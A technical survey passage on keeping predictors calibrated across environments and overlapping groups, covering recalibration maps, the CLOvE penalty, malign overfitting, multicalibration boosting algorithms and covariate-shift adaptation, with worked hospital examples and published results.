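Some assumption about how new environments relate to known ones is unavoidable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, consider two classifiers that disagree on at least one input. A new environment could consist entirely of that input, labelled so that the chosen classifier is wrong. So no rule that uses only known environments to choose between the two, whether by accuracy or calibration, can guarantee the more accurate one in every environment.

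### Three practical methods

Wald and colleagues propose three ways to bring real models closer to calibration in every environment. The simplest is to train many models, discard those whose accuracy on held-out cases from the known environments is below a chosen threshold, and pick the remaining model with the lowest average ECE across those environments. On Colored MNIST, the digit benchmark with misleading colours, they trained 100 models with each of three methods. Average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the penalty of IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation. The evidence is strong for this benchmark, which is built around a single spurious feature that varies between the training environments, the situation the theory describes.

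The second method is a recalibration map, and it is the only one of the three that is purely post-processing. Ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled cases can leave a predictor miscalibrated in each environment. The alternative fits a non-decreasing map z to the environment where it does worst:

minimise over z the largest, over environments e, of (1/N_e) Σ_i (z(f(x_i)) − y_i)²,

where the sum runs over the N_e held-out cases from e. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

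The aim is to limit the worst miscalibration, but the formula limits the worst squared loss, which also includes uncertainty that no map can remove. In the first example of this report, patients with a score of 0.9 were ill at rates of 0.85 and 0.95 in two hospitals. Replacing 0.9 with a number q gives expected losses of

0.1275 + (q − 0.85)² and 0.0475 + (q − 0.95)².

The first hospital has the larger loss for any sensible q, because its outcomes are less predictable. The method therefore gives q = 0.85, which is right for the first hospital but off by 0.1 for the second. The pooled map would have kept 0.9, which is off by only 0.05 for each, so fitting for the worst environment has doubled the worst calibration error. Subtracting the lowest possible loss at each hospital from that hospital's loss would give 0.9 again.

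The worst-environment fit can favour a difficult environment. Like any recalibration map, though, it can calibrate non-invariant scores in every environment only by mapping different scores to the same value.

The third method, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), changes the model itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

minimise Σ_e loss_e(f) + λ Σ_e r_e(f), with r_e(f) = (1/m_e²) Σ_{i,j} (c_i − p_i)(c_j − p_j) k(p_i, p_j).

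Here m_e is the number of cases from environment e. The confidence p_i is the larger of f(x_i) and 1 − f(x_i), and c_i is 1 if the more probable answer was right and 0 otherwise. The kernel k(p_i, p_j) measures how similar two confidences are. The penalty is large when, among cases with similar confidence, the confidence tends to be too high or tends to be too low.

If the model gives every case in an environment the same confidence p and is right a fraction a of the time, the penalty reduces to k(p, p)(a − p)². Each of the two hospitals with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.0025 times the kernel's value, but applying the same formula to the pooled cases would give zero. The penalty is also zero for some useless predictors, so it has to be combined with an ordinary loss.

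Wald and colleagues state that the penalty is zero only if f is perfectly calibrated in every environment. With confidence defined as above, this is not quite true for yes/no outcomes, because scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same confidence and their errors can cancel. Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of patients with these two scores:

| | Rate at a score of 0.8 | Rate at a score of 0.2 | Share of answers that are right |
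|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 70% | 10% | (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% |
| Second hospital | 90% | 30% | (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% |

In each hospital, the expected confidence equals the share of right answers, so with unlimited data the penalty is zero even though the scores are not calibrated in either hospital or invariant between them. The penalty does work in the two-input example, because the positive and negative cases there mirror each other. Using f(x_i) and y_i in place of confidence and correctness would fix the problem in the hospital example.

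### The 2021 experiments

Wald and colleagues tested the methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic differences between environments. FMoW asks what land is used for in satellite images, and the measure is accuracy in the worst of the new regions. Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue image contains a tumour, with a new hospital for the test. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its environments are demographic groups. These are the results for ordinarily trained models, as average accuracy over four training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

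| Dataset | Original | Pooled isotonic | Worst-environment isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% (1.6) | 33.1% (2.1) | 37.2% (3.5) | 44.2% (1.8) |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% (14.4) | 71.2% (8.9) | 71.2% (8.6) | 75.8% (4.9) |
| CivilComments | 63.7% (2.6) | 77.0% (0.5) | 79.0% (0.8) | 80.4% (0.7) |

CLOvE also gave the highest accuracy on FMoW and Camelyon17 for models first trained with IRM or with DeepCORAL, a method that aligns the features of different environments. On CivilComments, for models trained with IRM, it scored 68.5%, slightly below the 69.0% for pooled isotonic regression.

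The task in the fourth dataset, PovertyMap, is to predict an index of household wealth from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. CLOvE does not apply to this regression task. With ordinary training, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.832 before recalibration, 0.827 after pooled recalibration and 0.834 after worst-environment recalibration. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Worst-environment recalibration improved models trained with IRM more, from 0.735 to 0.815, but pooled recalibration alone raised their correlation to 0.812.

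The researchers changed the standard data splits where they could, so that the held-out data came from several environments. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with other published results on WILDS. CivilComments has no new environment at test time, only groups whose proportions and difficulty vary, so results on it can't show that calibration carries over to new environments.

### What the gains in accuracy can come from

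If calibration within each environment caused the improvement, the worst-environment map should clearly beat the pooled one, which ignores the environments. It did on FMoW, but on Camelyon17 pooled recalibration raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the worst-environment version added nothing. On CivilComments, pooled recalibration accounted for 13.3 points of the 15.3-point improvement.

In these two yes/no tasks, a non-decreasing map can change accuracy only by moving the decision threshold. Suppose that in every hospital, 70% of the patients to whom a model gives a score of 0.4 are ill. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies 30% of these patients correctly, and after a map sends 0.4 to 0.7, it classifies 70% correctly. But it still ranks patients exactly as before, so any influence that technicians' marks had on the ranking remains.

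A better-placed threshold is useful, but finding one requires no theory of invariance. The accuracies alone can't distinguish the two explanations. To separate them, one could compare the maps with a threshold chosen on the same held-out cases, or report AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't change under a strictly increasing map.

The Camelyon17 results are also noisy. Accuracy before recalibration has a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs, so the standard error of its average is about 7 points, more than the gain from recalibration. Each map adjusts an already trained model, so comparing accuracy before and after within each run would be more precise, but the paper reports only averages and standard deviations. The standard deviation falls to 8.9 after recalibration, which would make sense if recalibration mainly improved a few runs with badly placed thresholds.

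The FMoW results better support using the environments. FMoW has more than two classes, and adjusting each class's score can change which class comes first, so the argument about thresholds does not apply in the same way. The worst-environment map beat the pooled one by 4.1 points, about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, and it also did better with the other two training methods. But the map was fitted to the environment with the highest loss, and the test measured accuracy in the worst region, so any method that favours difficult regions might have helped, whether or not it improved calibration.

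CLOvE retrains the top layers and can change the ranking, so its larger gains can't come from a threshold alone. The main results don't include a control with the same layers retrained without the penalty, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the extra training. Wu and colleagues later compared their algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, with CLOvE in tests where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

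### Why a penalty can fail in a large model

A model with enough parameters can fit every training case perfectly. It can then be nearly certain of each answer and always right, so it looks calibrated on the training data in every environment, whichever features it relies on. A calibration penalty computed on that data then has little effect on the model.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem isn't limited to any particular penalty. They study linear classifiers with two training environments and far more features than cases. One direction in feature space carries a stable signal, and another carries a spurious signal whose strength varies. In this model, several common conditions, including calibration in each environment, amount to ignoring the spurious direction.

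For some strengths of the two signals, any learning method that separates the training cases by a minimum margin will, with at least 99% probability, have an error of at least 50% in the worst environment. Some classifiers fit the training data perfectly and ignore the spurious signal, but the training data do not contain enough information to identify them.

A two-stage method succeeds in the same setting. It first fits one classifier per environment on half the data. It then uses the other half to set just two numbers, the weights for combining the classifiers, under the constraint that the result treat both environments alike. Two numbers can't fit hundreds of held-out cases perfectly, so the constraint has an effect. This second stage is a form of post-processing that uses two scores per case instead of one.

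In simulations with 800 cases from one environment and 100 from the other, five invariance methods, including IRMv1, beat ordinary training when there were few features. As the number of features grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. *Malign Overfitting* also tests a penalty on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The penalty was meant to equalise the rate of missed cases between backgrounds, but it stopped working at about 1,000 features. The same penalty in the second stage of the two-stage method reduced the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, however many features there were.

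This favours fitting any correction for differences between environments on held-out cases. It does not show that a monotone map is sufficient, because the successful second stage could give one classifier more weight than the other and so change the ranking of cases.

### Tests of calibration as a selection rule

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* tests a method similar to the first. Liu and colleagues saved 51 versions of each network during training and kept those whose accuracy on the known environments was within half a percentage point of the best. From these they chose one using a combination of cross-entropy and a calibration error computed for each class. They fixed the tolerance and the two criteria on one benchmark, then compared this method with the usual rule of taking the most accurate version on two other benchmarks, using five training methods and 360 training runs.

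Calibration in the new environments improved slightly. A version of the ECE based on squared differences fell by about 0.0024, and cross-entropy fell by 0.03. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may have been no gain. The strong link between calibration and accuracy on Colored MNIST did not reappear. However, this comparison is stricter, because versions from one training run that have nearly equal accuracy differ much less than 300 separately trained models.

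The rule also lowered accuracy in 118 of 540 runs, which include the benchmark used for development, and by at least a full percentage point in 76 of them. Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, provided most of what the more elaborate selection offered. When Liu and colleagues applied it after the selection, the two rules ended with almost the same ECE, and the usual rule had slightly lower cross-entropy.

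The accuracy threshold was essential. Without it, choosing the lowest ECE on the Office-Home benchmark selected the untrained network in 94.4% of runs, with an average accuracy of 2.55% in the new environment. An untrained network is seldom right and has very low confidence in all of its answers, so it is well calibrated in every environment despite being useless, much like a constant prediction.

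*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) uses a different criterion, the variance of calibration measures across environments, to judge how closely several practical versions of IRM approach the original goal. This variance can be small even when a predictor is miscalibrated differently in each environment. The pooled predictor in the two-input example had the same ECE in both training environments, so the variance was zero, but its errors in one environment had the opposite sign to those in the other. Comparing the outcome rates at each score across environments would reveal this difference.

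### When a fitted map transfers

A map fitted in one environment works in another if the same map is close to best in both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tests this directly on the confidence that language models express in words. The models were overconfident on every dataset, but by different amounts. When two datasets had similar gaps between average confidence and accuracy, a map fitted on one did almost as well on the other as a map fitted there. When the gaps differed more, the map fitted on the dataset itself tended to do better.

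Occasionally, a calibration map fitted on another dataset did better than one fitted on the new dataset. This happened when the models were only slightly miscalibrated on the new dataset, so the signal was weak and the map fitted there picked up noise. A map from another dataset can therefore be worth using even when a few outcomes from the new one are available.

However, the size of the gap in a new environment can't be calculated from the scores alone, because accuracy depends on the outcomes. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. Its ECE was 0.032 on recordings of the SO-101 robot and 0.148 on 459 attempts from unseen domains, and the squared loss rose from 0.033 to 0.162. On the unseen domains, the model often gave probabilities below the true success rate, so a user who lowered the scores to correct for the overconfidence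 typical of neural networks would have made them worse. *RoboJev* suggests checking labelled cases from the new domain before choosing a decision threshold.

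## Adjusting predictions until many overlapping groups are calibrated

In the examples so far, each patient came from exactly one hospital. But a patient can also be over 70 and have diabetes, and a score calibrated at every hospital can still be too low for either group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a real example, a system that identified high-risk patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors found that the system's calibration error differed between racial groups, which could give those groups unequal access to care.

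### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement. It starts from a collection of groups, each defined by a rule about the input x, such as "over 70" or "has diabetes". The groups can overlap. A predictor f is multicalibrated on the collection if

E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] = v

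for every group S in the collection and every score v that f gives to members of S. If the collection includes the group of all patients, this covers ordinary calibration too.

A weaker condition, now known as multiaccuracy, compares only the averages over each whole group:

E[Y − f(X) | X in S] = 0.

Suppose everyone in a group has a risk of 0.5, and a predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The predictor is accurate for this group on average, but every prediction is off by 0.5.

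Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated within the community, but the lender would refuse members who were very likely to repay. If a simple rule can identify these members from the lender's records, adding that rule to the collection prevents such predictions.

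The collection of groups can't include every possible group, because the predictor would then need each person's true probability, which can't be learned from a sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest groups that a simple rule can define, such as any combination of four attributes. The number of groups matters less than how they relate to the outcome. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) note in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* that a constant prediction is nearly multicalibrated even on a very large number of randomly chosen groups, because these groups all have about the same average outcome.

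### Why the adjustment must use the inputs

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.3, and 300 of them are ill. Their true rates depend on age and diabetes:

| Patients | Number | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither over 70 nor diabetic | 500 | 24% |
| Over 70 only | 200 | 30% |
| Diabetic only | 200 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 60% |

The score is calibrated overall, but 40% of the patients over 70 and 40% of the diabetic patients are ill. A recalibration map can't give these patients different predictions, because they all have the same score.

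Fitting one map for each group, as for separate hospitals, doesn't work either, because the groups overlap. A hundred patients are both over 70 and diabetic, and each group's map would give them 0.4, although their true rate is 0.6. Fitting a map for every combination of attributes is impractical, because 20 yes/no attributes have more than a million combinations, most with few or no patients.

### The basic algorithm

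The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoids listing the combinations. It looks for a group and a score level where the average residual, y − f(x), differs from zero by more than a chosen tolerance. It adds that average to the predictions for those cases, then searches again using the new scores. It stops when it finds no such group and score level.

For the 1,000 patients, let the collection contain the patients over 70, the diabetic patients and the group of all patients, with a tolerance of 0.05. The algorithm then needs three rounds:

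| Patients | True rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Over 70 only | 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Diabetic only | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared loss | | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.201 |

In round 1, the patients over 70 have an average residual of +0.1, so their scores rise to 0.4. (The diabetic patients have the same residual, and the algorithm could have started with them.) In round 2, the diabetic patients with a score of 0.4 have a residual of +0.2. These are the 100 patients who are also over 70, although the collection has no group for that combination. In round 3, the remaining patients with a score of 0.4 have a residual of −0.1. Round 3 undoes their increase from round 1, which had also raised the scores of the higher-risk patients.

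The algorithm stops there because each score is now within 0.05 of the true rate for every group in the collection. The score is still 0.06 too high for the 500 patients who belong to neither smaller group, but the algorithm doesn't correct this because those patients are not a group in the collection.

### Why the algorithm stops

Each round lowers the squared loss by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the chosen cases make up a share m of the population and have an average residual of d. After adding d to their predictions, their expected squared loss is

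E[(Y − f − d)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2d·E[Y − f] + d² = E[(Y − f)²] − d²,

because E[Y − f] is d for these cases. The loss over the whole population therefore falls by exactly m × d². In the three rounds above, it falls by 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003, 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 and 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. If a shifted prediction lands outside the interval from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearer end lowers the loss further.

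The loss starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0. If the algorithm acts only when d is larger than α in size and the cases make up at least a share m of the population, it must stop within 1/(mα²) rounds. With α = 0.05 and m = 0.1, the limit is 4,000 rounds, far more than the three in the example.

For multiaccuracy, m is the share of the smallest group, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call γ, so the number of rounds is at most of order 1/(α²γ). Multicalibration takes longer because it divides each group by score. If scores fall into bins of width α, and the algorithm ignores any bin that holds less than a fraction α² of the group, the limit is of order 1/(α⁴γ). The limit on rounds also limits the complexity of the final predictor, which is the original model followed by a list of corrections.

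In practice, the algorithm has to estimate each residual from a sample. If the estimate is d′ instead of d, the loss falls by m × (d² − (d′ − d)²), so the correction helps as long as the estimation error is smaller than the residual. A harder problem is that the algorithm can end up correcting the sample's noise, because each round's score levels depend on earlier corrections that came from the same data.

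Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can influence the estimates. The required number of cases then grows like log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). When α and γ are both 0.1, dividing by the denominator multiplies the logarithm by ten million, so the bound is of little use for planning a real study.

Searching the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. A learning algorithm can sometimes speed up the search by looking for a rule that predicts the residuals slightly better than chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, multicalibration is as hard as this learning problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

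Every exact correction lowers the squared loss, so multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy the way equal error rates can. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that any predictor has a multicalibrated version whose squared error is less than 6α higher. This bound is reassuring only when α is small. At α = 0.05 it allows an increase of 0.3, while always predicting 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to the squared error of predicting the true probabilities.

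Multicalibration also helps users with different aims. Gopalan and Hu explain that a predictor that is multicalibrated on a rich class can do about as well as the best member of that class under any loss from a large family, even though nobody chose the loss in advance.

### LSBoost and regression on each level set

A predictor is calibrated exactly when no recalibration map lowers its loss. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove the corresponding result for multicalibration. They replace the groups with a class H of grouping functions h(x), which can take any real value, and require

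E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0

for every h in H and every score v. A function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the earlier definition. They also assume that scaling a function in H or adding a constant to it gives another function in H. Then f is multicalibrated exactly when, on every level set, no function in H predicts the outcomes with a lower squared error than the constant v. If H contains only constants, this is the earlier result about recalibration maps.

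One direction of the proof generalises the calculation for shifts. Suppose the expectation above has a nonzero value a. Replacing v with v + ηh(x) lowers the squared loss on the level set by 2ηa − η²E[h²]. The best choice, η = a/E[h²], lowers it by a²/E[h²]. When h is the indicator of a group that makes up a share q of the level set and has an average residual of d, a is qd and E[h²] is q, so η is d and the loss falls by qd², as before. In the other direction, if f is calibrated and the squared error of some h is lower than that of v by b, then a is at least b/2, so f isn't multicalibrated.

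This leads to a simple algorithm called LSBoost. It groups cases with the same current score, runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on the inputs within each group, and replaces the scores with the regression's predictions, rounded to a fixed grid. It repeats these steps until the squared error almost stops falling.

In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose the regressions are linear in two yes/no inputs, over 70 and diabetic. The first regression gives 0.218 to patients with neither, 0.355 to those with only one and 0.491 to those with both. A linear regression can't do better, because it has to add the same amount for diabetes in both age groups. But the patients now have three different scores, and fitting a separate regression for each score gives 0.24, 0.30 and 0.60. These are the true rates, so LSBoost needs only two rounds, ignoring rounding.

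Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that LSBoost stops after at most 2B/α rounds, where B is the largest squared value of the grouping functions that the guarantee covers. With B = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 200 rounds, however many functions there are. But α limits the square of the expectation above, averaged over the level sets, so large errors on small groups can easily go uncorrected. If a group makes up 1% of every level set and its predictions are all off by 0.5, the expectation is 0.005 and its square is 0.000025.

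Multicalibrated predictions can also differ from the true probabilities. Suppose patients fall into four equally large sets, depending on whether they are over 70 and whether they are diabetic. The true rate is 40% for patients who are one but not the other, and 20% for those who are both or neither. The average is then 30% among patients over 70, among diabetic patients and overall, so a constant prediction of 0.3 is multicalibrated on all three groups. A linear regression on the two inputs gives the same constant, and LSBoost stops immediately.

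Globus-Harris and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this. Every multicalibrated predictor has the lowest possible squared error if and only if, on every set of cases where the true probabilities vary, some function in H does better than the best constant. The linear functions don't meet this condition on the four sets of patients. Adding an input for "over 70 and diabetic" would fix the problem here, but with real data nobody can check the condition on every possible set.

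### MCBoost and its limit

Another boosting method, MCBoost, makes small corrections instead of replacing all the scores at once. Michael Kim and co-authors developed it in papers from 2019 and 2022, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) analyses a general version.

In each round, an auditor, such as a small regression tree, fits a function h to the current residuals on one part of the held-out data. The algorithm then uses a second part to measure the violation, which is the absolute value of the average of h times the residual, divided by the root mean square of h. If the violation is at most α, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it moves the predictions by a small multiple of h. To aim for multicalibration and not just multiaccuracy, the auditor also has to divide the cases by their current score. The same procedure can adjust predicted quantiles, such as the length of stay that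 90% of patients do not exceed, by replacing squared error with a different loss.

Ye and Li prove that with unlimited data, suitable step sizes and a good enough auditor, the predictions converge to a Bregman projection of the best possible predictor, f*. The Bregman divergence between two predictors f and g is

D(f, g) = L(f) − L(g) − ⟨∇L(g), f − g⟩,

where L is the expected loss. The last term is the change in loss that one would expect from the slope of L at g, so D measures how far the actual loss at f lies above a straight-line forecast from g. At f*, the slope is zero, so D(f, f*) is simply the excess loss of f. Projecting f* onto a set of predictors therefore means choosing the member of the set with the lowest expected loss. With squared loss, this is the member closest to f* in mean squared distance.

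The set in this theorem contains every predictor formed by adding a weighted sum of the auditor's functions to the starting predictor, along with the limits of such predictors. Suppose the auditor can propose only a constant, a shift for patients over 70 and a shift for diabetic patients, and can't divide the 1,000 patients by score. MCBoost then converges to 0.218, 0.355 and 0.491, the same numbers as the first regression in LSBoost. These predictions are correct on average for both groups, so they are multiaccurate. But they aren't multicalibrated, because 60% of the patients with a score of 0.491 are ill.

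In the limit, the residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the auditor's functions, not just with each function separately. This adds little when the auditor uses a fixed list of groups but a great deal when it uses trees, since a sum of ten trees, each two splits deep, can divide the inputs into as many as 4^10 regions, or about a million. Ye and Li consider identifying this larger class a central contribution. Earlier papers had left the class unspecified or equated it with the auditor's own functions.

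The guarantee at the stopping point is weaker. For any function in the larger class with a root mean square of 1, the remaining violation is at most 2α/κ, where κ is the share of the largest possible violation that the auditor finds. If α is 0.01 and κ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2, which is too large to be useful. A small measured violation can therefore mean either that the predictor is nearly multicalibrated or that the auditor is poor. Estimating κ is hard because it requires finding the largest violation. A poor auditor also slows the algorithm. For squared loss, the theorem guarantees only that each round multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − κ²/4, which is a reduction of 1% if κ is 0.2.

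### Early stopping

With unlimited data and suitable steps, no MCBoost correction raises the loss, so better calibration doesn't reduce accuracy. With a finite sample, corrections can raise the loss because the algorithm also fits noise. Suppose it divides 1,000 held-out cases with an event rate of 30% among 16 cells and estimates each cell's rate separately. This adds about 16 × 0.21/1,000 = 0.0034 to the expected squared loss, which is more than round 3 removed in the earlier example.

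Ye and Li illustrate this trade-off with simulated data. Using more groups and finer score ranges improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error, especially when many cells had few cases. Ordinary boosting, which minimises only the overall error, reached a lower squared error than MCBoost. Random forests often had a lower squared error than linear models but could have larger average errors within groups, so accuracy alone did not guarantee calibration.

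Running MCBoost for too long made the predictions worse. The best stopping point depended mainly on the total size of the steps, so halving the step size roughly doubled the best number of rounds. With more data, the best stopping point came later and the range of good stopping points was wider. Choosing the stopping point by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of the fitting, worked well across the settings.

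The choice of auditor also mattered. An auditor that could only shift all cases in a score range by a constant achieved little and tended to raise the error after a few rounds, as expected, since such an auditor produces a recalibration map. Trees and linear functions of the inputs reduced both the groups' average errors and the overall error by much more. These results come from one simulated design with seven inputs and four demographic groups, so they illustrate the trade-off but not its size in real data.

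### When ordinary models need multicalibration

Hansen and colleagues tested whether multicalibration improves real models enough to justify the effort. They used five tabular datasets (on income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical spending), two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with a newer family called HJZ, which treats the problem as a game between two learning algorithms. On the tabular datasets alone, they ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models. Their main measure was the largest smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) in any group.

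These are the average results on the medical spending data:

| Model | Unadjusted | Original algorithm | HJZ | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
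| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. In three of the other tables, the gains for such models were at most 0.01. The exception was the mortgage data, where the unadjusted models were less well calibrated and the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. The last three models in the table were initially poorly calibrated, and multicalibration almost always lowered their worst group's error by at least 0.05 across the datasets.

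The original algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six models. This is probably because the best setting reserved all the training data for post-processing, which left no trained model to adjust. If so, the large improvement for naive Bayes came from replacing the model rather than adjusting it.

The measure also makes small improvements hard to detect. Groups had to contain at least 0.5% of the data, and the medical spending data have about 10,000 people, so the smallest possible group has about 50. If 15% of them had the outcome, the standard error of the observed rate would be about five percentage points, even before dividing the group by score. The results show that multicalibration brought no large gain to these calibrated models, but they can't rule out a gain of one or two percentage points in a small group.

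Ordinary training may partly explain the good results without post-processing. A linear regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with every input on the training data. If "over 70" is one of the inputs, the model's average prediction for patients over 70 equals their average outcome in that data. The same is true of logistic regression without a penalty. More flexible models can also correct errors at particular scores. Hansen and colleagues cite proofs that loss minimisation can make large neural networks multicalibrated, but these proofs assume an idealised training procedure.

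Multicalibration helped more with text and images. The original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer on tissue images, the error fell from about 0.07 to 0.02. For a network that classified product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, though accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%.

Isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method, was competitive with multicalibration. It reduced the worst group's error in four of the six experiments with text and images. For DistilBERT, a small language model that classified toxic comments, it lowered that error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms lowered it only to 0.043. A single map can help every group when the model is overconfident in a similar way in all of them. Isotonic regression failed where the groups or scores needed different corrections, or where the fit was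 too noisy, as with the decision tree and the support vector machine on the medical spending data.

Grouping questions, for example by difficulty, could also help correct the stated confidence of language models. Ye and Li describe a method that Detommaso and co-authors proposed in 2024 to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be a hallucination. The method forms groups by clustering similar texts or having a language model label them. According to Hansen and colleagues, Detommaso and co-authors found that the standard algorithm overfits easily and used early stopping and adaptive score ranges to limit this.

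The largest practical drawback of multicalibration is that it leaves less data for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to post-processing, while accuracy was highest at 10%. Using 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Post-processing on the training data occasionally helped, but it usually made no difference or did harm. On the credit default data, it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. When a model fits its training data closely, there is little left to correct in that data, as with the calibration penalties described earlier.

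The multicalibration algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and trying all the settings for one model on a tabular dataset with 100,000 held-out cases took one to two hours. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend first trying isotonic regression or another ordinary recalibration method and checking whether the worst group's error is already acceptable.

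## What stays calibrated when only the mix of inputs changes

An ordinary recalibration map is often enough for the groups within one population, but it can't keep a predictor calibrated when the mix of patients who receive each score changes. Under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed, a multicalibrated predictor can be calibrated on a population that supplied none of its data.

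### Weighting the source to match the target

The source is the population that supplied the outcomes, and the target is the new population. The density ratio w(x) is the density of the input x in the target divided by its density in the source. If 50% of patients in the source and 80% in the target are older, w is 1.6 for older patients and 0.4 for younger ones.

Averaging any function of the inputs over the source with these weights gives its average over the target. The residual y − f(x) also depends on the outcome, but under covariate shift its average at each x is the same in both populations. For every score v, therefore,

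E_target[(Y − v) · 1{f(X) = v}] = E_source[w(X) · (Y − v) · 1{f(X) = v}].

The left side is the target's total residual at v, which is zero for every v exactly when f is calibrated on the target. The right side is zero for every v exactly when f meets the multicalibration condition on the source with w as the grouping function. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, and anyone with source data can work on the second.

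In the earlier example, younger and older patients with true rates of 0.2 and 0.4 shared a score of 0.3. The weighted residual is 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which matches the error found earlier for this target. Separate predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 have an average residual of zero in each age group, so they stay calibrated for every mix of ages.

The condition is linear in the density ratio w, so multicalibration on a few groups ensures calibration on many targets. For example, a predictor that is multicalibrated on all patients, patients over 70 and diabetic patients is calibrated on every target whose density ratio is a constant, plus one fixed amount if the patient is over 70 and another if the patient has diabetes.

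### One predictor for many targets

The density ratio is usually unknown when a model is built. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) therefore adjusts the predictor for a whole class of possible ratios at once, in order to estimate the average outcome in a target population, such as its death rate.

The standard method for this task is propensity weighting. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a case with inputs x comes from the source, in a pool drawn equally from the source and the target. The density ratio is then (1 − e(x))/e(x), so a propensity score of 0.2 means a ratio of 4. Analysts fit e(x) to inputs from both populations, usually by logistic regression, and then average the source outcomes using the resulting ratios as weights. Every new target requires its own sample of inputs and a new fit. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate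 the ratio without such a sample.

Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor on the source, using the boosting algorithm described earlier. To estimate the average outcome in a target, an analyst averages the predictions over that target's records. Fitting the predictor doesn't require those records, so a research organisation could publish one predictor for many communities to use.

A predictor is universally adaptable if, for every target, its error in the average outcome is at most slightly larger than the error of propensity weighting with the best score from a chosen class. The reason this is possible takes one line. Let w be the true density ratio and c a ratio from the class. Then

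E_target[Y − f] = E_source[c(Y − f)] + E_source[(w − c)(Y − f)].

If f is multiaccurate on the class with tolerance α, the first term is at most α in size. The second is at most the average distance between w and c, because outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. If the class contains the true ratio, the error is at most α, and the same f satisfies this bound for every target whose ratio is in the class.

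Kim and colleagues call their condition multicalibration but note that it is the weaker condition of multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy is enough to estimate the average outcome in the target population. Calibration on the target also requires the weighted residuals to average to zero on each level set of the predictions. *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends the approach to treatment effects, for example by adjusting separate predictions for treated and untreated patients and taking the difference.

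### Death rates in two health surveys

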